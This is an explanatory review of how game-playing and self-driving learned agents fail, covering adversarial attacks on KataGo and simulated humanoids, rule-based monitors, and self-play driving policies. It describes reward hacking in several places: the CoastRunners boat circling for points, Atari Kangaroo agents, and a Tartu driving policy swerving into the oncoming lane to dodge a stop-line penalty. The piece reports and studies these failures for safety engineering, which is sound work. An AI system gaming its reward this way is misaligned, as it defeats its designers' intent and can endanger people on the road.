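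DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the war game StarCraft II in a league of agents, some of which learned to beat particular others. KataGo's self-play lacked this kind of variety. OpenAI noted in 2019 that AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private but lost its live match. The loss shows that the league had not made AlphaStar unbeatable, though one loss to a professional is not evidence of an exploit.

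### Easier games and unfamiliar levels

Game-playing agents can also fail when their opponent isn't playing well, or isn't playing at all. In Pong, an Atari tennis game, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good clue to the height of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learned to rely on this clue. They play worse when researchers hide the opponent's paddle or change how it moves, even if the only change is that the paddle stands still while the ball approaches the agent. Tools that highlight the parts of the screen affecting an agent's choices did not reveal the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from sensible play.

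Blüml and colleagues created more than 200 variations on Atari games by altering the games' memory as they ran. Some only change colours. Others make the game easier, for example by stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. For 15 games, they compared trained agents with about 130 people who weren't expert players. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 more and then played a variation. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. The most robust of the standard agents, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in ten of them. Most of the methods tested date from 2015 to 2020, but one from 2025 did worse than IMPALA.

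These figures exaggerate how often a small change does damage, because the researchers picked variations that most agents played badly and that they expected people to cope with. Across a wider set of variations on 17 games, IMPALA's average score fell but stayed above that of expert humans. Colour changes hardly affected agents that first convert the picture into a list of objects, but most changes to the gameplay still made them play worse. None of the agents trained on the variations, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would have helped.

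One remedy is to vary the training conditions from the start. CoinRun, a platform game developed at OpenAI, generates its levels automatically. Karl Cobbe and colleagues found in 2019 that agents trained on thousands of levels still did worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, although training on more levels narrowed the gap.

Variety also helps only with the features that vary. CoinRun's coin always lay at the far end of the level, so an agent could succeed by heading there and ignoring the coin. When other researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the Atari variations, takes this as a sign that automatically generated levels may not be enough. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer, but someone first had to realize that the coin's position mattered.

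### A reward for the wrong thing

In reward hacking, a system collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known case in 2016. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the agent's reward was its score, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more on average than human players.

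This agent was very good at what its training rewarded, so in one sense it was not making a mistake. More training with the same reward would only have made it better at circling, so fixing the problem required a different reward. The failure was also constant. Anyone who watched a single race would have noticed it, but the score alone suggested a superhuman player.

Agents in more recent tests behave similarly. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her baby but also earns points for punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue.

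### Opponents that behave strangely

Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack on KataGo, published a forerunner of it with other colleagues in 2020. They attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play to compete in simple physical games. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. They stopped the runner from learning further and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% as much experience as the runner had trained on. The new blocker lay on the ground and moved its limbs, never learning to block, yet the runner often fell over without being touched. In a penalty-kick game, an adversarial goalkeeper also won by crumpling to the ground. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the adversary knelt instead.

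The researchers then hid the blocker's movements from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical opponent position. The runner beat the adversary almost every time, though it did worse against normal blockers. So the adversary had been winning mainly by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by physically stopping it. Retraining the runner against the adversary protected it from that adversary, but a newly trained adversary could beat it again. Wang, Gleave and colleagues later found a similar pattern in KataGo, a far stronger program.

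A search can also produce strange situations by changing the starting positions rather than the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) tested TiZero, one of the best trained agents for a football video game. The search program repeatedly altered the starting positions of a scene and estimated how much better than TiZero another policy would do from there. It divided the pitch into 160 areas and, for each area and comparison policy, kept the scene where TiZero fell furthest behind. These scenes revealed varied weaknesses, including offside mistakes.

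Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, tested small self-play agents against an adversary that removes some of their legal moves. In the largest poker game, the agent lost an average of 0.09 points per hand with all its moves available, 0.63 when moves were removed at random, and 3.00 when the adversary chose which to remove. In a chase on a small grid, always removing the same move had almost no effect because the agent found another route, but choosing which move to remove in each position turned a winning agent into a losing one. Agents that kept training with the moves missing did not recover.

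This test is harsher than Gleave's and harder to interpret. Even a perfect poker player would win less if an adversary could forbid the best move, so some of the loss comes from the handicap rather than from a flaw in what the agent learned. Gleave's runner kept all its moves and only had to run past an opponent lying on the floor, so a handicap can't explain its losses.

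## The argument from games to vehicles and the differences between them

Wang and colleagues' warning about autonomous vehicles takes up a single sentence at the end of their paper, and Wang and colleagues don't spell out the steps that lead from Go to the road. The argument needs something like these four premises:

1. A learned controller can outperform every human on average and still fail badly in some situations.
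2. Training leaves flaws of this kind in the controllers of cars and aircraft, as it did in KataGo.
3. Vehicles will get into the situations where their controllers fail, by chance or because somebody arranges it, often enough to matter.
4. When that happens, neither the vehicle's other systems nor the people nearby will reliably prevent serious harm.

KataGo's defeats establish the premise about average performance. Wu, its developer, told Scientific American in 2024 (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The other three premises are about vehicles, so game results cannot establish them.

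Some conclusions don't need all four. If vehicle controllers can have such flaws, a good average record doesn't prove that a car has no disastrous ones. Predicting that driverless cars will be unreliable also requires knowing how often they run into their flaws and what happens when they do. Wang and colleagues argue for something close to the first conclusion, that better average performance won't bring robustness by itself and that engineers will have to work on robustness separately.

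### How far the Go result generalizes

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays far better than humans, and because Go is a contest, a program that wins on average has already coped with opponents who were trying to beat it. Some researchers had hoped that self-play would make systems immune to attack, according to Discover's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player* (2022), because a program that plays itself should find its own weaknesses and learn to cover them. If a program with these advantages still loses to an attack that takes little compute, systems without them probably have exploitable flaws too.

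But Go also helps the attacker. One misjudged group can decide the game, and the adversary has a hundred moves or more to set its trap while KataGo has to keep responding. The adversary can also train against an exact copy of KataGo any number of times. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they suggest testing this by attacking strong programs in other games.

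Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) argue in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the training method is the problem. A team at DeepMind had trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose method KataGo adapted. The opponent won 90% of games when the copy didn't search and 65% when the copy searched 800 positions per move. Gleave and colleagues take the exploits against KataGo and the AlphaZero copy as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. That seems right, but both programs learned Go by self-play, so the exploits are much weaker evidence about a network that learned to drive partly from recordings of people.

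There was a similar dispute in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, which its author later retitled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. One commenter thought the flaw was a problem with one particular program, but withdrew the objection after a member of the team pointed out that other leading programs had it too. Someone who doubts that the result applies to cars can still fairly object that the flaw is a problem with one particular way of making Go programs.

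KataGo's flaw survived training because vulnerable rings were too rare in its training games for the network to learn a correct way of counting. Driving has the same problem, which is a better reason to expect similar flaws in vehicles. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making driverless cars safe to the rarity of dangerous events and the enormous number of ways traffic scenes can vary. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares training on recorded driving to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. He points out that the sample will probably contain no jackpot, though the jackpot is the most important outcome.

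The situation missing from the training data can be an ordinary one. In one of Koopman's examples, a person stands with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training data surely contain people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not enough examples of this difference.

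Failures of this sort can happen without an adversary, and Gleave and colleagues treat them separately from attacks. They think it is unwise to use current AI where somebody has a motive to attack it. For safety-critical uses, they call for "serious caution" because the situations an AI meets in use always differ somewhat from those in training.

Gleave also argued in *Scientific American* that if researchers can't repair such flaws in a domain as simple as Go, they have little near-term prospect of repairing similar ones in chatbots. This argument doesn't apply as directly to cars, because how hard a flaw is to repair depends on more than the simplicity of the domain. The repairs to KataGo failed against adversaries that trained afresh after each repair, but most of what a car meets on the road doesn't adapt to the car.

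### Meeting a flaw and being led into it

Suppose a car's network mistakes a large mirror for open road. In ordinary traffic, the car comes up behind a lorry carrying an uncovered mirror at just the wrong angle once per million miles. This is the encounter rate, or how often ordinary use reaches the flawed situation. Someone who knows about the flaw can pull out in front of the car with a mirror on a trailer and cause the mistake 97% of the time, which is the attacker's success rate. A researcher could stage thousands of these attacks without learning anything about the encounter rate, because the researcher decides when each one happens. KataGo's 97.3% loss rate is also an attacker's success rate, since it comes from an experiment with an attack in every game.

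Both numbers contribute to the total. Let λ be the encounter rate per mile, *a* the number of attacks per mile and *s* the attacker's success rate. If the car always makes the mistake when it meets a mirror by chance, its failures per mile are

λ + a · s

If nobody attacks, *s* has no effect on the failure rate. With the figures above, attackers double the failure rate once they make about one attempt per million miles. The Go experiments measured *s*. For cars, *a* depends on how many people want a driverless car to fail and have the means to cause it, which experiments on neural networks cannot measure.

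A rarely encountered flaw can still be a serious problem for a large fleet. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so its fleet would meet the mirror about four times a week. Waymo also equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, so an ordinary driver would meet it about once in a lifetime. If one encounter in 100 killed somebody, this flaw alone would cause about two deaths a year in the fleet, or about one per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate of 1.10 from all causes of road death.

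The size of the fleet doesn't make any mile more dangerous, so a fair comparison with human drivers still has to be per mile. Four encounters a week would also give engineers plenty of chances to notice the flaw. A flaw that the fleet meets once in 50 years is much harder to find, but it does little harm if it is the only one.

### How many flaws remain

Koopman mainly worries that there are a great many flaws of that rarer kind. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars that each have an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. Over a billion test miles, each car has about 1,000 surprises.

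- **100 kinds of surprise.** Each kind turns up once per 100 million miles. The test exposes every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all.
- **100,000 kinds of surprise.** Each kind turns up once per 100 billion miles. The test exposes about 1% of them. After the engineers have fixed every one they saw, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

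Koopman suspects that real traffic has a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of events that are each too rare to worry about but together make up much of the risk. In the post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that if so, repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures might never make it acceptably safe. The car would also have to recognize that it was in an unfamiliar situation. In *Edge Cases*, Koopman sets the more modest goal of catching enough rare events to make the remaining risk tolerable, and thinks even this is easily a decade away, if engineers can do it at all.

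A company could check which imaginary car its own resembles by using a statistical rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The rule estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind as the share of surprises so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. By the end of the test, that share is practically zero for the car with 100 kinds of surprise and about 99% for the car with 100,000.

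It is hard to decide which surprises are of the same kind. KataGo has few known flaws if every attack that captures a ring counts as one kind, but many if each arrangement of rings and liberties counts separately. For safety, two surprises belong together if fixing one also fixes the other. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked in 2023 whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many misjudgements that a new adversary would always find another. The following year, Tseng and colleagues found that new ring attacks beat each repaired version, which suggests that there are many misjudgements.

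Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, takes a somewhat more hopeful view of rare failures. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. Karpathy recalled a Waymo demonstration in about 2014 that was practically perfect. A short ride can look perfect even when the system lacks most of the nines that a product needs because of the harm a failure on the road can cause.

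Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in five years, or about one every two years. Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, so going from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 100 million takes five nines, or ten years at that pace. That is slow, but reliability could keep improving without a fixed limit. Koopman's heavy tail of rare failures is a worse problem because a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many miles to find. The work per nine can stay constant only if the fleet keeps growing, simulation supplies the missing miles, or one repair fixes many failures at once.

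Patel suggested that newer AI models might offer a shortcut of this last kind. They already have general visual knowledge and some common sense, so they might understand a person waving traffic down another road without special training. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this they could do without that training. His remarks about nines are an experienced engineer's impressions, not measurements, and he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo. Plotting the failure rate of each software version against the miles and engineering effort behind it would show whether each additional nine really takes about the same amount of work.

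Waymo's cars may still have many rare flaws, but by the company's count they have 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same roads. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, responds to such comparisons by arguing that safety involves more than a net failure rate. For example, self-driving cars could reduce total injuries while shifting some of the risk to people who were safer before.

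### Differences that favour vehicles

**Most road users try to avoid a crash**, whereas a Go opponent exploits every mistake. A driver who sees another car drifting out of its lane brakes or sounds the horn, so many mistakes on the road do no harm. Some people deliberately interfere with driverless cars, but KataGo's adversary worked against it on every move. Other drivers' reactions offer less protection when they can't foresee the mistake. Self-driving cars sometimes brake hard for no visible reason, for example. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Missy Cummings, who has advised NHTSA on safety, put their rate of rear-end collisions at roughly twice that of cars with human drivers.

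**Companies can restrict the conditions in which their vehicles operate.** KataGo has to respond to any legal position, whereas a taxi company can define an operating domain that leaves out snow or motorways. This removes hazards that the engineers know about, but unknown hazards can remain inside the domain. Koopman gives the example of a network trained on data from dry roads and from rain. It might treat a road still damp after a shower as fully dry or fully wet, and nobody drawing up the domain would think to exclude damp roads.

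**A car can have hand-written rules and separate monitors that overrule its network.** KataGo's search, by contrast, tends to repeat its network's misjudgements. Waymo tried networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, but concluded that they didn't offer enough safety guarantees, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

In Koopman's version of a runtime monitor, a conventional "checker" intervenes whenever a learned "doer" takes the vehicle out of a region that engineers have defined as safe. To keep the rules simple, they leave some safe conditions out of this region. Safety then depends entirely on the checker, however unreliable the doer is. This works well for something like a speed limit but less well for perception, because a checker that enforces a safe distance from the car ahead has to detect that car. When a driverless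 Cruise car hit the back of a bus in March 2023, its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had correctly detected the bus, but Cummings recounts that the car's model of the bus rejected the lidar data.

**A car can often stop.** A Go player can't wait for help in the middle of a game, but a car that is unsure can slow down, pull over or contact a remote assistant. It first has to detect that something is wrong. KataGo would have done this badly, because its estimate of its chances usually fell too late to save the ring. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, quoted in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, wants an "outer loop" around learned systems to detect unfamiliar situations, because the systems tend to fail in them. Koopman considers this problem far from solved, since learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they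 haven't been trained for.

Even when the car asks for help, the assistant needs time to understand the scene and enough control to act on it, and may still make a mistake. Stopping can also cause a crash. In June 2022 a Cruise car braked halfway through a left turn, and an oncoming car ran into it.

Engineers can repair a car between failures, and wet roads, unlike KataGo's adversaries, don't adapt to the repair. The most relevant result from Go may therefore be that Wu's retraining worked against the original adversary. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* welcomed the attack because it exposed a weakness that developers could then remove. For cars, this approach would mean searching for failures before release and training on them.

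Retraining doesn't always work, though. Koopman cites a failed attempt to train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and speculates that bad behaviour is especially hard to remove from networks that handle everything from sensors to steering. Roads also change. Cummings points out that networks need regular updates for new kinds of vehicles and new roadworks, and that a fleet may meet unfamiliar buses when it moves to another city.

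### Differences that count against vehicles

**Sensors are imperfect.** KataGo receives the exact position of every stone. A car has to infer its surroundings from cameras, radar and lidar, so it can fail even if its policy would have chosen correctly with the right information. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or roadworks.

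Cummings goes further in Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), calling neural networks nondeterministic by design and giving the example of a chatbot that answers the same question differently the second time. The comparison is imperfect because chatbots vary mainly by picking words partly at random, which a driving system doesn't have to do. But a car never receives exactly the same input twice, so its behavior can still vary. A better example is Cummings's earlier observation that a self-driving car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun.

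A Go program trains on the real game, but a driving simulator only approximates the road. KataGo's flaw therefore didn't come from an inexact simulation. A car that trains in a simulator can have flaws like KataGo's as well as flaws caused by the simulator's errors. Those errors also make adversarial search less informative, because a search in simulation may find crashes that couldn't happen on a road and miss crashes that depend on something the simulator leaves out.

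**Nobody can list every situation a self-driving car might meet.** Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, far too many to check, but its rules generate all of them, so a search can in principle reach any flaw. No such rules generate the situations on a road, and Koopman notes that simulators and test tracks can only test what someone has thought of. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that existing safety standards have a related weakness. They concentrate on reducing the risk from hazards that engineers have identified, and assume that a person is supervising the vehicle. A car that drives itself through an open world also has to deal with hazards that nobody has identified.

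**Vehicle failures can cause irreversible harm.** KataGo could lose thousands of games for research and start the next one undamaged. Engineers can't let a car practise fatal crashes, and if they repair cars after each failure, people may already have died. Cummings flew F-18 fighters for three years as computers took over much of the flying in naval aviation, and recalls that about one person a month died, always because of problems between pilot and machine. Those aircraft didn't have learned controllers, so the deaths aren't evidence about neural networks, but they show how many lives can be lost when engineers learn from accidents.

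Human drivers make different mistakes, but all cars with the same network share its flaws. Imagine 1,000 cars, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing today. If they fail independently, an average of one will fail. If they can only fail from the same cause, there is a 99.9% chance that none fail and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is the same, but remote assistants and ambulances can cope with one failure more easily than with 1,000. Cummings told *Physics Today* that when the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped to wait for remote operators and the city was gridlocked. An advantage of shared software is that one successful repair can reach every car.

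**An aircraft can't stop in the air.** A car's fallback system may only have to work for the few seconds it takes to pull over, but an aircraft's has to keep it flying and then land it, possibly an hour later. That makes the fallback a second flight controller, which needs its own evidence that it works. Test aircraft with learned controllers use monitors and pilots as a fallback. Aircraft usually have more space around them than cars and more time to react, so they may have longer to recover from an error of judgement at high altitude.

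### How to test the differences

Each of these differences is partly a claim about how often something happens, so evidence could show how much it matters.

| Difference | Evidence that would test it |
| --- | --- |
| Road users avoid crashes | How often other people's reactions prevent a crash after a driverless car's mistake, compared with a human driver's |
| Restricted conditions | Failure rates near the limits of the operating domain, and how often cars cross those limits without detecting it |
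| Monitors and hand-written layers | The share of the network's dangerous choices that the other layers fail to stop |
| Ability to stop | How often cars slow down or ask for help before a failure, and how often stopping causes a crash |
| Repairs between failures | Whether a repaired failure returns in a slightly different form |
| Imperfect sensing | Failure rates in simulation with exact positions and with realistic sensor data |
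| No exact simulator | How well failure rates in simulation predict those on roads |
| Unlisted situations | The share of new incidents that are unlike any earlier one |
| Irreversible harm | Whether near misses reveal the causes of fatal crashes before anyone dies |
| Shared flaws | How strongly failures across a fleet cluster in time |
| No stopping in the air | How often the fallback lands safely from any point in a flight |

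Some of these tests need failures that are too rare to collect by ordinary driving. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the certification company DNV, gives the example of one car following another. At most speeds and distances nothing happens, but near the limit of safe driving a sudden stop by the leading car causes a collision. Nearly all random tests cover safe cases, so DNV asks whether testers can concentrate on the dangerous ones and still estimate how likely a collision is in normal operation.

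Testers can estimate a car's collision rate from simulations of dangerous cases if they know how common those cases are. Suppose recorded traffic shows that a car faces a sudden stop at close range once per 100,000 miles, and that it collides in 20 of 1,000 simulations of such stops. Its estimated rate of these collisions is 2% of one per 100,000 miles, or one per 5 million miles. Random simulated driving would take about 100 million miles to produce the same 20 collisions. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the traffic records, and it covers only this kind of collision.

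Using an adversary can reveal dangerous cases but not how common they are. In Go, the adversary found the rings, and Wu estimated from his knowledge of ordinary games that they arise less than 0.1% of the time. For a car, engineers would need both to search for situations in which it fails and to have enough records of normal traffic to estimate how often it would meet each one.

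## Driving policies trained by self-play in simulation

In 2025 a team at Apple trained a driving policy by self-play, the method behind KataGo, on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic, without any recordings of people driving. The policy averaged 17.5 simulated years between incidents when it drove among careful copies of itself. Other self-play policies have crashed far more often when the cars around them weren't copies. All of these tests took place in simulators, so they are better evidence of whether self-play leaves flaws in driving policies than of how often a real car would encounter those flaws.

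### How Gigaflow works

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called Gigaflow. The simulator is very fast because it heavily simplifies traffic. Vehicles are rectangles moving on a map, and the policy receives the road's outline and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, so it never has to interpret a camera image. One machine with eight graphics processors runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, and the full training run fitted 9,500 years of driving into less than ten days.

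Each vehicle starts at a random place on a variant of one of eight synthetic town maps and has to reach random destinations. The same neural network drives all of them. To stop them all driving alike, the simulator gives each driver its own version of the reward. Reaching a destination earns one point, and a collision at a speed of v metres per second costs

α + 0.1 · v

points, where α is a random number between 0 and 3. A crash at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) therefore costs the most careful driver four points and the most reckless driver one. Other random weights set how much a driver minds running a red light, braking hard or leaving its lane. The network receives its own driver's weights but not anyone else's, so it can't tell whether an approaching car intends to stop. Vehicle sizes also vary, up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply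 for no reason.

KataGo's self-play had no comparable variety of opponents. Gigaflow's training also skips the roughly 80% of its experience that turned out much as the network had predicted, and concentrates on the surprising moments. This makes better use of rare events, but it can't supply events that never arise in the simulator. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), of the company Applied Intuition, point out in *TerraZero* that Gigaflow's worlds contain no roadworks or clusters of crashed cars. Their self-play system adds both, along with jaywalkers, and trains on maps of real cities.

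### Benchmark results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three public benchmarks without further training. The scores are out of 100, but each benchmark calculates them differently.

| Benchmark | Other traffic | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, testing routes | Rule-based cars and staged hazards | 93 | 90 |
| nuPlan, Val14 | Rule-based cars that start from recorded positions | 93.8 | 92.2 |
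| Waymax | Rule-based cars that follow recorded routes | 99.2 | 94.3 |

It is impressive that a single policy beat all the earlier systems, since each of them was trained or designed for one benchmark. The CARLA and nuPlan results are less impressive than they look, however. Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's own maps, and Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that the nuPlan test is too easy, because a hand-written program that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores about 92.

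On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined them all and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scenario began with two road users already overlapping. Each scenario lasts eight seconds, so this is about one avoidable collision every 20 hours. Faulty recordings or erratic simulated drivers also contributed to those five, so the true rate may be lower, but it is still far higher than one every 17.5 years.

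### What the 17.5 years measure

The 17.5-year figure comes from a separate test in a modified version of the training simulator. An incident was any collision or departure from the road, however slight. The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and one study of human drivers in San Francisco found a crash every 24,800 km.

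The test was stricter than police reports because it counted every touch, but in other ways it was much easier than real driving. All 50 drivers were copies of the same policy, set to drive cautiously. The team also removed the random errors in how vehicles respond to the controls, replaced the erratic traffic lights with conventional ones, and made each vehicle appear slightly larger than it was so that drivers left more room.

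The result also can't be compared with the American death rate, because the simulator only detects contact and doesn't work out the damage. One incident per 3 million km is about 54 incidents per 100 million miles, while the American rate is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The test does show that self-play can produce policies that drive almost perfectly with one another, but it doesn't show how they would drive with other road users.

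### An attempt to build on Gigaflow in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia trained two policies in a similar way, hoping eventually to put one in a real car in their city (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026). One policy is a transformer, and the other, called Deep Sets, is a simpler network with some memory of its recent observations.

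| | Gigaflow | Tartu transformer | Tartu Deep Sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjustable numbers | 6 million | 638,000 | 596,000 |
| Training map | Variants of CARLA towns | Tartu | Tartu |
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 57 years | 630 years |
| CARLA, testing routes | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 | 18 |

CARLA's driving score depends on how much of a route the car completes and on its penalties for infractions. The transformer completed 84% of the distance on the testing routes, so its low score comes mostly from penalties. Few of the penalties were for crashes. Across the three sets of routes, it hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

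Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the transformer. About 84% came from a difference between the rules in training and those in CARLA. In training, a car was penalized if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully in the intersection when the light turns red. The other 16%, or about 18 violations, were reward hacking. The stop line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the policy avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. As with the boat that circled in CoastRunners, the reward encouraged this behavior. Gigaflow seems to have modelled traffic lights in much the same way but hardly ever ran a red light in CARLA, and Sisask and colleagues don't have an explanation for the difference.

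They also reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. Their training reward had no penalty for passing a stop sign, because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu. In 62% of the violations, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, the policy stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

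The raw counts therefore make the policy look more dangerous than it was, though some of its mistakes were serious. The gap between the two projects is also hard to attribute to any one cause, because the Tartu team changed the map, network, reward and amount of training at once.

### From one simulator to another, and to a real car

At first, the Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. In their training simulator, a steering command always had the same effect, but CARLA's cars respond in a more complicated way. The team solved this by giving each training vehicle its own steering and acceleration strengths, each between 90% and 110% of normal, and hiding these values from the policy. Without information about how sharply its car would turn, a policy had to keep checking where the car was going and correcting it, and this behavior carried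 over to CARLA.

That gap was between two computer programs, and moving to a real car would widen it. The Tartu policies receive perfect information about everything nearby, whereas real sensors make mistakes and miss objects behind walls. Sisask and colleagues consider the policies' collision rates still too high for real traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also worked entirely in simulation, and say their policy's value on real roads is unproven until someone transfers it to a real car.

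Some newer projects use self-play to train end-to-end networks, which drive directly from sensor data. In *TerraTransfer* (2026), a policy trained by self-play teaches such networks. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of one network that start close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the version trained to imitate recorded drivers drifts off the road. Self-play often puts a car in such positions, so the network gets practice in recovering that imitation does not provide.

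### Why traffic is not like Go

Go players want opposite results, but drivers mostly want the same thing, to arrive without a crash, and they need to agree on who does what. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and crash otherwise. Self-play rewards either habit equally. Copies of a policy that learn to keep left will never crash into one another, so their training record looks perfect, but they will hit every driver who keeps right.

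In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Designers can add rules to the reward one at a time, as Gigaflow's designers did, but they have to think of each rule first.

The Tartu policy developed a convention of this kind. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters in which one car was on a main road and another approached from a side road with a give-way line. Nobody crashed, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one case, so the two copies were evidently using some other cue to settle who went first. A human on the main road would expect to have priority and might not brake.

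Cooperative partners also hide a policy's mistakes. The Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to overtake in front of an oncoming car. In CARLA, both cars then stopped and stayed there because neither would give way. During training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver from the most reckless tenth, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The other driver's caution made little difference. A careful driver's good record therefore depends partly on other drivers being careful.

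### Traffic that isn't a copy

Distelzweig and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps and then changed the other drivers. One kind of replacement was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a car in its lane and sets its acceleration to

a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s\* its desired safe gap, and δ a constant, usually 4. The formula does not account for a car edging in from the side until that car is in front, so a policy that relies on other cars making room for it can fail.

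With a simple reward, the policy caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Among cars driven by the formula, its collision rate was about ten times higher and didn't steadily improve with more training. It did worst among replayed recordings of human drivers, although that test is unusually harsh because recorded cars can't react. None of these cars was trying to cause a crash, so ordinary traffic would expose this flaw, unlike KataGo's trouble with rings. The flaw would therefore matter more on the road.

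Distelzweig and colleagues didn't test Gigaflow's own policy, but they think its randomized rewards narrow the gap. The policy's good results among rule-based cars on nuPlan and Waymax support that view. They also tried a simpler remedy, in which a hand-written planner proposes 15 possible manoeuvres and the learned policy takes over only if none of them is acceptable. On nuPlan's collision-avoidance measure, the learned policy alone scored 91.5 out of 100, the hand-written planner 97.9 and the combination 98.4.

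More self-play is an inefficient way to remove the failures that remain. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy trained for 100 billion steps. Most of its remaining failures were timeouts, where it kept giving way until it ran out of time. The program went back to a moment before the failure, retried the drive in styles from cautious to aggressive, and trained the policy on the retries that succeeded without causing new crashes for others. This fixed a substantial share of the timeouts with only 1% more training, and the policy's scores improved in all eight kinds of traffic tested. Self-play may not be necessary for good results. *DriveZero* (2026) found that it had no consistent advantage over training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic.

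### Thirty minutes of human driving

The most direct way to teach a policy human conventions is to show it some human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play and penalised it whenever it gave a low probability to actions the imitator favoured. The policy gained its skill from about 63 years of simulated driving, while the penalty nudged it towards human habits. *SPACeR* (2025) had used the same idea with a much larger model of human driving.

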